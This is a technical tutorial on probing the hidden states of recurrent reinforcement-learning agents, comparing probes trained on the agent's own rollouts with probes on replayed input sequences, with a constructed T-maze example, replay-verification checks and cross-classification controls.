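# Testing probes across an agent's own rollouts and replayed inputs

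## Probes, rollouts and replays in agents with memory

A probe is a small decoder trained to predict a variable, such as a position or a colour, from the internal activations of a neural network, while the network itself stays unchanged. If the probe also succeeds on recordings it was not trained on, the activations carry information about that variable in a form the probe can use. When the network is an agent that chooses actions in an environment, researchers can record its activations while it acts, so that its choices determine what it observes next, or while they feed it a fixed sequence of observations that its outputs don't affect. A probe that predicts well while the agent acts can fail on the fixed sequence. This failure has several possible causes, with quite different implications for what the agent remembers. One way to separate them is to train probes in each condition and test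 them in the other.

### Agents that carry a state

Many tasks withhold part of what an agent needs at the moment it needs it. A recurrent network copes by carrying a vector of activations, the hidden state h_t, from one time step to the next:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})

Here o_t is the observation at step t, a_{t-1} is the action the agent took one step earlier, and f is the learned update rule. Further layers turn h_t into the next action. Because each state is computed from the one before it, h_t depends on the starting state, all observations up to step t and all actions before it. If a network receives the same history twice from the same starting state, it produces the same h_t both times, barring random noise in the update, no matter who chose the actions. Some recurrent agents do not take the previous action as an input, so a_{t-1} drops out of their equation.

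Task-relevant variables are worth looking for in h_t. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate the future reward of each action in environments where only part of the state is observable. They compared the hidden states with the belief, the probability distribution over the environment's possible states given the history so far. The mutual information between the two, which measures statistical dependence of any form, rose during training for variables that mattered to good control and fell for those that did not. A linear probe is more limited because it finds only what a weighted sum of activations can recover.

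### Linear probes and their scores

For a variable with two values, such as left and right, a linear probe computes a score s = w · h_t + b, where w holds one weight for each unit of the hidden state h_t and b is a constant. A positive score counts as "left" and a negative one as "right". Researchers fit the probe by choosing w and b, often with logistic regression, so that the scores classify a set of labelled examples correctly. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and b sets the point along that direction where the prediction flips. For a continuous variable such as position, researchers fit a linear regression and report its error.

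Held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions on recordings outside the training set. With equal numbers of left and right trials, guessing scores 50%. Because h_t changes gradually in a recurrent agent, randomly assigning individual time steps to training and test sets puts many near-copies of training examples in the test set. Assigning each episode entirely to one set avoids this.

A second common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen "left" example scores higher than a randomly chosen "right" example, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. Accuracy and AUROC can differ sharply. Suppose two left trials score 3 and 2, and two right trials score 1.5 and 0.5. All four scores are positive, so the probe labels every trial "left" and its accuracy is 50%.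 But the AUROC is 1 because both left trials score higher than both right trials.

Neither score establishes that the agent uses the variable. A high value means that the information is there for a linear readout.

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, for example, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained foraging agents in a simulated arena of 96 by 96 cells, where an agent sees only a 9-by-11 window around itself. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Its memory is a gated recurrent unit (a standard type of recurrent network) with 512 units, which receives the current observation but no previous action. The researchers recorded h_t throughout the agents' own episodes and fitted ridge regressions (linear regressions with a penalty on large weights) to predict the agent's position a given number of steps earlier or later. They trained each decoder on the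 first 75% of every episode and tested it on the last 25%. The decoders beat the chance baseline up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future when predicting position relative to the starting point, but not when predicting position relative to the agent's own body.

The study has two main limits. During training, the network also had to output its own position from h_t, and decoding fell to chance when the researchers removed this objective. The result therefore concerns networks trained explicitly to output position. The second limit, which matters more here, is that every recording came from the agents' own behaviour. These agents explored in widening loops around the starting point, later went back to known food patches, and occasionally returned to the start. A decoder that predicts the agent's position 50 steps ahead could be using something like a plan or regularities in how the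 agent moves. A single decoder worked across many arenas, so it did not depend on any one layout, but the agent's habits were the same in all of them. Feeding the network a path it did not generate would distinguish between these two explanations.

### Acting and being fed

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and an on-policy rollout is a recording made while the agent's own actions determine what it observes next. The hidden state h_t produces an action, the action changes the environment, and the environment produces the observation that updates the hidden state. A replay is a recording made while the agent receives a fixed input sequence. The network still updates h_t and computes an action at every step, but the action does not affect the next observation. In a self-replay, the sequence comes from an earlier episode of the same agent. In a foreign replay, it comes from another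 agent, a person or a script.

"Replay" has two other meanings in the same literature, neither of which is intended here. In training, agents often learn from past experience stored in a replay buffer, as in *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019). In neuroscience, replay is the reactivation of past experience in the hippocampus, and *Brain-Like Replay Naturally Emerges in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) studies an artificial counterpart.

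The same network can be tested on both replays and rollouts. In *Behavioral imitation with artificial neural networks leads to personalized models*, researchers trained recurrent networks on video frames from individual people's gameplay to predict which buttons each person pressed. In a foreign replay of held-out sessions, the predictions matched 62 to 68% of the player's actions, against a chance level of 0.8%. The researchers then ran a rollout by sending the networks' predicted actions back into the game. The networks progressed through levels and often finished them.

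Replays appeal to researchers mainly because they give every agent the same input. Two agents that act for themselves soon see different things, so a difference in their activations may reflect only a difference in what they saw. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, had to work without a common set of stimuli. Their method normally compares networks by their responses to the same stimuli, such as pictures of objects. But their recordings came from a simulated rat moving freely, so they sorted its continuous behaviour into 50 clusters and compared the average activity in each.

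Replay also allows comparison with people or animals. *Advances in deep reinforcement learning enable better predictions of human behavior* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2025) recorded 23 people playing three arcade games and passed the screens they saw through three game-playing networks. A linear model then predicted the players' button presses from the networks' outputs. The most advanced network, SEED, which has a recurrent memory, did best in all three games. In the racing game Enduro, its predictions correlated with the players' actions at 0.48, against 0.30 for the simplest network. *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2026) repeated this with players in a brain scanner, predicting brain activity from the networks' activations, and SEED again did best. Such moment-by-moment comparison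 requires a replay, because the network has to receive what the person saw. Replays can also take an agent into situations it would seldom reach by itself, such as the seconds before a rare accident.

However, a replay can give the network histories that its own behaviour would hardly ever produce. The players in the scanner averaged 69.5 points in Breakout, where SEED averages 768.4. A network at that level spends much of its own play on screens these people rarely reached, and the screens they did see may be just as unfamiliar to the network. The starting state and the previous-action input can also differ between a replay and the network's own play.

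Cutting the loop between action and observation can itself change how an agent's memory evolves. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone whose recurrent agent temporarily loses control to an external supervisor. They paired each interrupted flight with an uninterrupted one from the same starting conditions. When they fed both copies of the agent identical observations after the interrupted one regained control, the difference between their recurrent states kept shrinking, but it shrank much less in free flight. They say this is probably because altered memory changed the drone's commands, which changed its flight path, and the new observations then altered the memory again.

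### A cue in a corridor

The T-maze is a classic test of memory in reinforcement learning. In the version that *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes, the agent's first observation shows whether the reward lies up or down at the end of a hallway. Later observations give no hint. At the junction, the correct turn earns 4 points and the wrong one loses 0.1, so the agent has to remember one bit of information for the length of the hallway. In a related T-maze, *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) found that networks that passed its test carried at least the full information in the cue through the corridor and dropped it after the junction.

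The running example is a constructed variant, and all its numbers are made up. A recurrent agent sees a left or right cue at the start, walks down a corridor and must turn to the cued side. The corridor is wide enough for the agent to stray sideways, and the agent observes its distance from each wall. As it walks, it tends to drift towards the wall on the cued side.

Such drift is a realistic worry. Some T-mazes exclude it by design, like the one in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the agent observes only the cue and how far along the corridor it is. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) keeps the player in its T-maze from acting on the cue for a set number of steps and then moves it to the centre of the maze, to prevent it from recording the cue in its own position. Agents do exploit such openings when they can. In a task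 from *Explain My Surprise* (2022), where the colour of a column determines which objects to collect, an agent without memory learned to keep the column in view.

Now an experimenter records many rollouts in the constructed maze, half with each cue, and fits a linear probe that predicts the cue from h_t halfway down the corridor. On held-out rollouts the probe is right 98% of the time. Next comes a foreign replay. A script generates walks down the same corridor, each beginning with a left or right cue, but the scripted walker's sideways drift is unrelated to that cue. The experimenter feeds these sequences to the same network and applies the same probe, with w and b unchanged. It is right 51% of the time. Writing A(a→b) for the accuracy of a probe trained in condition a and tested on held-out data from condition b, with "on" for on-policy and "rep" for replay:

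A(on→on) = 98%, A(on→rep) = 51%

With 1,000 replayed walks, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way, so 51% is indistinguishable from guessing.

The scripted walks are unfamiliar, and the updates they cause may have overwritten the memory in the network before the halfway point. An agent that lost the memory this way would have no basis for choosing a side at the junction.

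Alternatively, h_t may still contain the cue but encode it differently under replay, along another direction in activation space or with a shifted offset, so that the old w and b no longer decode it correctly. The agent's memory could then be intact.

The probe may also never have relied on the memory of the cue. If the agent is on the cued side of the corridor in 98% of rollouts, a probe that detects only sideways position scores 98% there and about 50% in the replay. Sideways position would then be a condition-specific correlate, a feature that predicts the cue in one recording condition but not the other, and the high on-policy score would not be evidence of memory.

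More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the two accuracies are consistent with all of them. Two further pairings would complete the comparison, including one that scores a probe trained on the replay itself.

Conrad and colleagues found the same ambiguity in real measurements. They fitted linear probes to hidden states from uninterrupted flights under 250 random seeds, checked them on 250 other seeds, and applied them to states recorded after an interruption. The probes did worse on those states, most consistently for the agent's next action and for past quantities that new observations could not restore. The researchers warn that the information may be gone or may remain in the hidden state in another form, so they also fitted separate probes to each condition. Their case resembles the T-maze example, but the drone's agent is back in control when the states are measured.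 They describe no probe trained on interrupted flights and tested on uninterrupted ones. No published study seems to have run the full comparison, in both directions between rollout and replay, on a recurrent reinforcement-learning agent.

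## What a replay changes, and how to verify it

In the constructed corridor example, the probe's accuracy fell from 98% on rollouts to 51% on scripted walks, which the agent did not control. A short proof shows that in a deterministic network, the loss of control cannot by itself weaken the memory.

### The same inputs give the same states

Suppose a researcher saves everything that went into one rollout: the weights, the initial hidden state h_0, every observation o_t and every previous action a_{t-1}. The researcher then feeds the saved inputs to the same network in the same order. The claim is that the hidden state h'_t in this self-replay equals the original h_t at every step.

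The proof is by induction. At the start h'_0 = h_0, because the researcher restored the initial state. Now suppose that the two recordings agree at step t−1. Then

h'_t = f(h'_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}) = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}) = h_t

so they agree at step t too, and hence at every step.

The environment is not an input to f, so the update is the same whether or not the agent's action caused the next observation, as long as f receives the same numbers. A probe therefore gives the same prediction on both recordings at every step, and A(on→rep) equals A(on→on) on the same episodes. In the corridor, the missing 47 percentage points must come from either the content of the scripted walks or the way the experimenter fed them in.

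This result also holds for the many policies that output a probability for each action and then sample one, provided the experimenter feeds the recorded action into the next update and discards the newly sampled one. In a self-replay, the network computes the same probabilities, but a new sample may pick a different action.

Lack of control can still matter indirectly, because it permits sequences that the agent's own behaviour would not produce, and those sequences can affect the hidden state. The agent's next action depends on its hidden state, so h_{t-1} contains information about what the agent was about to do. If the agent was about to step left but o_t shows the right-hand wall coming closer, the update can respond to that conflict, even in a network with no action input.

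### What can break the match

The observations in a foreign replay differ by design, and a single unusual one can have a lasting effect. In *POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) had a trained recurrent agent generate a trajectory in CartPole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart. They then added noise to one observation, kept the rest of the trajectory fixed, and recomputed the agent's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward from each action. Fifty steps later, the corrupted observation could still change which action had the highest Q-value. After 100 steps, it turned the Q-values negative but left the preferred action unchanged. *POPGym Arcade* presents this as a proof of concept, covering one simple task and one type of recurrent network. However, a foreign replay may contain many unfamiliar observations rather than one.

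Other differences are mistakes in the set-up, and the starting state is easy to get wrong. PyTorch's *Recurrent state lifecycle*, part of the current TorchRL documentation, describes a flag that marks the first step of each episode and makes the library reset the hidden state to zeros. If the flag is present but always false, the state carries over from one episode to the next with no error message, and the rewards still look plausible. In the corridor, the hidden state could then carry traces of one walk's cue into the next. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries two vectors from step to step, and a replay has to restore both.

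TorchRL can process a whole sequence in one call instead of step by step. According to its documentation, this mode stores a usable hidden state only at the end of each trajectory and fills the earlier slots with zeros. A probe applied to those slots receives the same vector every time and scores at chance, which a researcher could mistake for lost information. Running the network one step at a time avoids this.

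A replay may also begin partway through an episode. If the cue appears at step 1 and the replay starts at step 10 from a zero state, the cue never enters the network. The researcher therefore can't use the probe's failure to judge how well the agent remembers.

Missing inputs can do as much damage. The recurrent agent in *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) receives its last action and last reward along with the current observation, so a replay of observations alone would leave out two of its three inputs. What happens next depends on how the network uses them. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, compare several designs. In the additive design the update is

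h_t = σ(W_x x_t + W_a a_{t-1} + b)

where x_t combines the observation with the previous hidden state, W_x and W_a are weight matrices, b is a constant vector and σ is a nonlinear function such as tanh. If an experimenter feeds in zeros instead of the action, the term W_a a_{t-1} disappears, which shifts the argument of σ by a fixed amount for each action. In the multiplicative design, every term is a product that includes an entry of a_{t-1}. Zeros then make the whole sum zero, and since tanh(0) = 0, h_t is zero as well. The network loses its entire memory at that step. So the same slip can look like a changed encoding in one agent and like total forgetting in another. This follows from the equations, and Schlegel and colleagues did not test it.

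Randomness inside the network also breaks the match. Some agents draw a random latent variable at each step and use it in the update. Dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units, has a similar effect, so it should be off in both recordings. Experimenters can save the latent draws and feed them back during the replay. The draws then count as inputs, and the same proof applies. This isn't possible when replaying stimuli to animals, because experimenters cannot restore an animal's internal noise.

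### Which action to feed back

In a foreign replay, an agent with an action input needs a value for a_{t-1}. The experimenter can supply either the recorded action or the action the agent just computed, which the replay ignored.

Only the recorded action is sure to match the next observation. Suppose the scripted walker steps left, from three cells away from the left wall to two, while the agent's own output was "right". The recorded action gives the network the pair "left, two cells", which obeys the rules of the maze, while the agent's own output gives "right, two cells", which no rollout in this maze could contain. Given the second pair, an agent that tracks its position from its moves and observations may estimate it wrongly. If the probe then fails, the contradiction could be the cause, so the experimenter would learn little about the effect of the scripted path.

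Using the recorded action also has a drawback. The agent may hardly ever choose that action in that hidden state, which would make the combination unfamiliar. But the environment could have produced it, and many agents encounter such combinations in training. For instance, Schlegel and colleagues had their agents pick a random action with a probability of 10% in the control tasks.

The recorded action is therefore the better default. Feeding back the agent's own output tests something different, such as how a robot's memory evolves when its motors stop responding to its commands, and belongs in a separate condition. Some recordings, such as video of a person using different controls, contain no action that the agent could have taken. No action input is correct for these recordings, so an agent that doesn't take actions as input is easier to study.

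### Stale states and burn-in

Researchers who train recurrent agents on stored experience have faced the same problem. The training program updates the weights on short sequences cut from episodes in the replay buffer. Most of these sequences start in the middle of an episode, so the program needs an initial hidden state for them.

*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem and introduced an agent called R2D2. The simplest solution, a zero start, begins every sequence with a hidden state of zeros. This takes little compute, but the network would rarely be in that state mid-episode. Another solution is to store the hidden state while the agent acts and load it again for training. The weights have changed by then, so the stored state differs from what the current network would compute from the same history,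 a mismatch called recurrent-state staleness. With burn-in, the program runs the network over the first part of the sequence only to update the hidden state, then trains on the rest. This reduces the error from either start. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) lists R2D2's original settings as 40 steps of burn-in followed by 80 steps of training.

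Kapturowski and colleagues measured the error by its effect on the Q-values. In simplified form, the discrepancy is

ΔQ = ‖Q(h_stale) − Q(h_fresh)‖ / max|Q|

where h_fresh is the state recomputed with recent weights, the vertical bars denote the length of a vector, and the same weights turn both states into Q-values. Dividing by the largest Q-value makes the result comparable between tasks.

ΔQ suits training, where the outputs matter, but it is a poor check for a probing experiment. Halfway down the corridor, the best action is to keep walking regardless of which side the cue was on, so the Q-values may hardly depend on the cue. A replay could erase the cue from the hidden state and still leave ΔQ close to zero. For probing the hidden state, a better check is to compare the hidden states directly.

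Burn-in also works least well where a memory lasts longest. In a hypothetical network where the difference between two hidden states is multiplied by 0.9 at each step under identical inputs, about 1.5% of the starting error remains after 40 steps. If the multiplier is 0.99, 67% remains. A network that retains a cue for hundreds of steps has to preserve the difference between "left" and "right" throughout, so it will also preserve an error in that direction. And if the cue came before the burn-in began, a network started from zero cannot recover it, however long the burn-in, unless later observations reveal it again.

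Stored states can become stale even when the data are recent. *Stale hidden states in PPO-LSTM*, a blog post by kandouss, examines proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training method that discards its data after each round of updates. The weights change enough within a single round to make the stored states outdated. Recomputing the states every few updates had little effect on the reward in a task that needed little memory, but a large effect in a task where the agent had to find several goals and cycle between them. These results are averages of only three runs.

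More recent methods recompute more of the history. The agent of Clark and colleagues processes the previous 160 observations whenever it needs a hidden state in training. To limit the computation, it passes the images through a fixed network once and stores the results. PyTorch's guidance is to sample unbroken stretches of experience and keep the markers of episode boundaries.

A probing experiment can usually avoid burn-in. The weights no longer change, so the researcher can replay each episode from its first step with the saved weights that produced the rollout. Staleness is a risk when the researcher probes hidden states saved during training or replays old episodes through a later version of the agent.

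### Transformers and rounding error

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of text or encoded observations and actions. It has no hidden state that it updates at each step. In the usual design for generating text, each layer computes its activations at position t from the previous layer's activations at positions up to t.

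The identity holds here as well, by induction over layers instead of time steps. If two runs have the same tokens up to position t, their vectors for those tokens match. If the activations in one layer match at all positions up to t, those in the next layer match too. The activations at position t therefore depend on the weights and the token prefix, whether the model generated that prefix or a researcher supplied it. The whole prefix has to match, including the system instructions and the markers between turns in a replayed conversation. If the researcher saved only the text, retokenizing it can give a different sequence.

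On real hardware, rounding makes the match approximate. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can depend on the batch size, the number of sequences it processes together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) recounts work at Thinking Machines Lab that traces much of the variation between supposedly identical language-model runs to this cause. Recording rollouts one at a time and replaying them in large batches introduces the same variation. Fixing the random seed does not remove it, because the seed controls only random draws.

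Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and number format affect probes in three language models. He ran the models with batches of 4, 8 and 16 and in several number formats, then compared activations by relative distance, the length of the difference divided by the length of the original vector. In a 32-bit format, changing the batch size left at least 99.9% of the vectors at the end of the prompt identical to the last bit in two models. In the third, the median distance was about 5 × 10⁻⁷. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits, the median was about 10⁻².

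These differences hardly affected the probes as long as the text stayed the same. Across all formats, 0.08% of probe predictions changed at the end of the prompt. The models then generated text, and rounding sometimes changed which token they chose. By the twentieth token, 12.9% of predictions differed between runs whose tokens had diverged, compared with 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched. Most of the instability came from changed outputs being fed back in as inputs, which a replay prevents by fixing the inputs. However, Khatri did not test recurrent agents, where each state feeds into the next. If such a network amplifies small differences, its states could diverge between runs even on identical inputs.

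Developers often generate text with one program and train the model with another. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that two such programs, given the same weights and tokens, assigned different probabilities to those tokens and sometimes disagreed about the most likely one. If the rollouts come from one program and the replays from the other, the comparison between conditions also includes the difference between the programs, so it is safer to record both in the same program.

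### Checking a replay

The check should start with self-replay, because the correct result is known in advance. The researcher saves all inputs, including actions, rewards, resets and any random latent draws, and replays whole episodes with the same weights, software, batch size and number format. The relative distance at each step is

d_t = ‖h'_t − h_t‖ / ‖h_t‖

Plotting the median and maximum of d_t across episodes at each step shows when a difference begins and whether it fades, which an average over the whole episode would hide. If the replay is working correctly, d_t is zero or close to the rounding error. Khatri's results suggest values below about 10⁻⁵ in a 32-bit format, though a recurrent agent may need its own threshold. *DiFR* (2025), which concerns checks on language-model providers, notes that exact equality is reasonable to demand only if the hardware and software are fixed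 and the calculations do not depend on the batch. Otherwise, the check needs a tolerance.

It helps to run the self-replay twice. If the two replays differ from each other by more than rounding error, something in the procedure is still random. If they agree with each other but not with the rollout, the likely cause is a wrong input, starting state or set of weights. The timing narrows it down further:

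| What differs from the rollout | Where d_t rises | Do two replays agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | First step, often fading later | Yes |
| Missed reset between episodes | First step of every episode after the first | Yes |
| Start of the history cut off | First replayed step, fading only for what later inputs restore | Yes |
| Previous action left out | Second step, when there is first an action to feed in | Yes |
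| Freshly drawn action fed back | First step after a draw that differs from the recording | No |
| Weights | First step, usually without fading | Yes |
| Dropout or new latent draws | First step, usually without fading | No |
| Zeros stored in place of hidden states | Exactly 1 at every step except the last | Yes |
| Batch size or number format | Any step, usually at the scale of rounding | Yes, if both use the same settings |

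Outdated weights and rounding can both make a replay differ slightly from the original run, starting at the first step. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes them by how they change during training. The difference due to rounding stays roughly constant, while the difference due to outdated weights grows as the weights change. Replaying one episode through several successive versions of an agent would distinguish them in the same way.

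The researcher should also compare the probe's predictions one by one. Overall accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many predictions change, because predictions that become correct offset those that become wrong. Khatri found that 2.76% of predictions had changed at the twentieth generated token, while accuracy had moved by only 0.31 percentage points.

Once self-replay works, the researcher can change one factor at a time, such as the batch size, the starting state, or the action input, and restore it before changing the next. The resulting curves of d_t show how much each factor matters for this agent. The researcher can then change a single observation, as Wang and colleagues did, to see how long an unfamiliar input affects the hidden state.

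The foreign replay comes last. It has no matching rollout, so d_t cannot be computed for it directly. A useful intermediate test plays the agent's own recording up to some step and then switches to the scripted inputs. The distance from the original rollout should stay at the rounding level until the switch.

Suppose that in the constructed corridor, self-replay reproduces every prediction and the probe again scores 98%. The experimenter then runs the scripted walks through the same code, with the scripted actions as input, and the probe scores 51%. The self-replay result rules out errors that would affect both replays, such as a wrong starting state or the wrong weights, but not errors in the scripted data. For example, the script may use 0 for "left" where the agent uses 1, or measure distances in different units. To catch such errors, the experimenter can carry out the scripted actions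 in the agent's own environment and compare the observations with those in the script.

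## Matching the recordings and computing the four accuracies

Once the replay procedure works, the experimenter has two sets of hidden states from the corridor, one from rollouts and one from scripted walks. The first probe's accuracies were 98% and 51%. Training a second probe on the scripted walks and testing it on both sets gives two more. The four accuracies are comparable only if the sets differ as little as possible apart from whether the states came from rollouts or scripted walks.

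### Cross-classification in brain imaging

The design comes from neuroscience, where *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) named it. A brain scanner measures activity in thousands of small volumes called voxels, and a classifier learns to use the pattern across voxels to predict, for example, what a person is seeing. In cross-classification, researchers train the classifier in one context and test it in another. If a classifier trained to recognise objects from brain activity while people look at them also works when people touch the same objects, the measured brain region probably represents objects similarly in both cases.

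One experiment in their review comes close to comparing rollouts with replays. In 2008, Dinstein and colleagues scanned people while they performed or watched the three hand movements of rock, paper, scissors. In one region of the parietal cortex, classifiers could identify the movement above chance within performing and within watching, but not when trained on one and tested on the other. The region might contain separate, intermingled groups of neurons for acting and watching. But two years later, Oosterhof and colleagues found transfer between performed and observed actions in the same region. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the later study's better method of selecting voxels may explain the difference, so a failure to transfer can result from the analysis as well as from how the brain represents the actions.

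Successful transfer can also mislead. If one of two objects attracts more attention whether people see it or hear it, a classifier can transfer by detecting attention. Similarly, if the scripted walker in the corridor also drifted towards the cued side, a probe that detects only sideways position would succeed in both conditions.

### Preparing the two sets

The experimenter first defines the label with a rule that applies identically in both conditions. This is easy for the cue, because the label is whatever the first observation showed, regardless of where the agent later turns. Labels that depend on behaviour are harder to define. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studies a network that solves box-pushing puzzles, and one of its probes predicts which box the agent will move next. In a replay, the next box could mean the one that the recorded actions move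 or the one the agent would have moved if it had been in control. Switching between these definitions could lower the probe's accuracy without any change in the network.

The rule for including episodes must also be the same for rollouts and scripted walks. An experimenter who keeps every scripted walk but only the rollouts in which the agent turned the correct way will discard most of the rollouts in which it forgot the cue. The agent's memory will then look better in the rollouts than it is.

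The next issue is class balance. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) recorded hidden states while two language models reasoned step by step, inserted each state into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and labelled the state by whether the answer was correct. In one model, only 17% of the states led to a correct answer, averaged over 25 tasks, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right 83% of the time. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained their probes on equal numbers of both classes and reported the AUROC, which does not depend on how common each class is.

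Researchers who prefer accuracy can rescale it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes the policies of reinforcement-learning agents, uses

recovery = (acc − maj) / (1 − maj)

where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent class. If 80% of the rollouts but only 50% of the replays had a left cue, an accuracy of 90% would correspond to a recovery of 0.5 in the rollouts and 0.8 in the replays. Rescaling does not repair the probe, though. When most training examples are "left", the fitted constant b favours "left", and the probe will mislabel too many right trials in a balanced replay. Using equal numbers of each cue in both conditions solves both problems.

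The time step matters because memories can fade. If the agent reaches the middle of the corridor in 20 steps and the scripted walker takes 30, then probing both "halfway" compares a 20-step-old memory with a 30-step-old one. Information can also build up over an episode. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022), the error in predicting a maze's layout starts high and falls as the agent explores, so the benchmark averages results over steps 500 to 1,000, when the error is stable. The Sokoban study left out the first five steps of each level, in case the network was still settling on a strategy. Any such cut-off has to apply to both conditions.

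The two sets should also cover the same positions equally often. If the scripted walker spends more time near the walls, the probe will be tested on states that were rare in its training set. But the experimenter should not match the relation between position and cue, because the scripted walks are meant to break that relation. The experimenter can do both by reusing the paths from the recorded rollouts and choosing the cue in the first observation by coin toss. The wall distances and actions stay the same, so the speed, length and positions match exactly, but the agent's side of the corridor no longer depends on the cue. About half of these walks keep their original cue, which makes them self-replays.

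The rollout and replay training sets should be the same size, because a probe trained on 5,000 rollouts will usually beat one trained on 500 replays even if the network encodes the cue equally well in both. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, reduced their training set from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 and then 400. Their probes became considerably less accurate at predicting the grammatical links between words, although the representations had not changed.

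Training set sizes can also become unequal by accident, because a test within one condition has to hold some episodes back, while a test across conditions seems not to need this. In *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019) simulated pairs of brain-imaging datasets with 32 trials each. They trained the classifiers for within-dataset tests on 26 trials and those for cross-dataset tests on all 32.

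Splitting the episodes into folds, and using the same folds for every comparison, prevents this. Mehrafarin and Konstas divided the questions in each task into five folds and scored each fold with a probe trained on the other four. They kept all states from one chain of reasoning in the same fold, and each corridor episode should likewise stay within one fold. The experimenter then tests each probe on the held-out fold of both conditions. A rollout and any replay made from it belong in the same fold. Otherwise, a probe trained on a rollout could be tested on identical hidden states labelled as replay, which would make the transfer look better than it is.

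Both probes should read the same part of the network. In one of Mehrafarin and Konstas's models, the average AUROC was 0.819 at layer 27 and 0.836 at layer 29, so comparing different layers could produce a small difference that might be mistaken for an effect of the condition. An LSTM has two state vectors, and the experimenter has to use the same one for rollouts and replays.

Most linear probes are regularised with a penalty on large weights, (α/2)‖w‖², where a larger α pushes the weights closer to zero. If α differs between the two probes, their accuracies may differ for that reason alone. Kaplan and colleagues also warn that a regularised classifier can neglect voxels that carry information in both contexts, because other voxels work better in the context it was trained on.

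Choosing α by its results on the test set would inflate the accuracy. Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided this by trying eight values, from 10⁻⁴ to 10³, on the four training folds only. For each task, they trained on three of these folds, scored the fourth, rotated through all four and kept the best value. A simpler way to compare two conditions is to use one α throughout, such as the value with the best average accuracy within the two conditions, and then repeat the analysis with smaller and larger values. If transfer changes a lot with α, the result depends on the probe's settings as well as on the network.

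The last step is scaling. Units with large activations would otherwise dominate the fit, so researchers usually standardise each unit:

h̃ = (h − μ) / σ

μ and σ are the unit's mean and standard deviation over the training set. The experimenter applies the same values to every test state, including those from the other condition. Computing them from the test set as well would leak information about the test set into the probe.

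Scaling the replay by its own mean and standard deviation would cause a subtler error. If the scripted walks add a constant to some units, a probe with a fixed threshold may fail on them. Separate scaling would remove the constant and make the probe work again, hiding a real change in the encoding. Nastase, Halchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-modal searchlight classification*, nevertheless recommend separate scaling when standardising each voxel in brain data. Their classifiers had to transfer between sounds and images, and the overall difference between the two senses could overwhelm the signal of interest. Separate scaling is therefore useful as an additional test of whether an encoding is the same apart from its offset and scale, but it should not replace the main comparison.

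These choices can change a study's conclusions. Nastase and colleagues tested for transfer in many small, overlapping spheres of brain tissue in the same 26 people. Without normalisation, 6,034 spheres passed their significance threshold. Standardising each voxel across stimuli raised the number to 6,721, and standardising each pattern across voxels raised it to 7,899.

### Controls

Even with perfectly matched recordings, a probe may reach high accuracy without relying much on the network's memory of the cue. One control is to fit the same kind of probe to the raw observation o_t and any other input the network receives at that step, such as the previous action. If the wall distances in o_t alone predict the cue with 98% accuracy in the rollouts, the hidden-state probe could also be relying on position, although this does not prove that it is. The experimenter can also add the last few observations,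 since the network may retain information about the agent's recent positions, but must exclude the first observation because it contains the cue.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* adds a control for the agent's behaviour. Its main probe uses recordings of the agent's own rollouts to predict the state of a hidden automaton, a simple machine that moves between a finite number of states. The probe could score well because the network tracks the state, or because the agent's behaviour confines the automaton to a few states that are easy to tell apart. A separate probe on random play helps distinguish these explanations.

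Another control shuffles the labels. In the corridor, the experimenter shuffles the cues among whole episodes, separately within each condition, and repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of α. Over many shuffles, held-out accuracy should average close to 50%, and its spread shows how much accuracy varies by chance. If the average is clearly higher, information has leaked between the folds. Nastase and colleagues shuffled labels only within each sense and each participant, because mixing labels across these boundaries can distort the estimate of chance accuracy.

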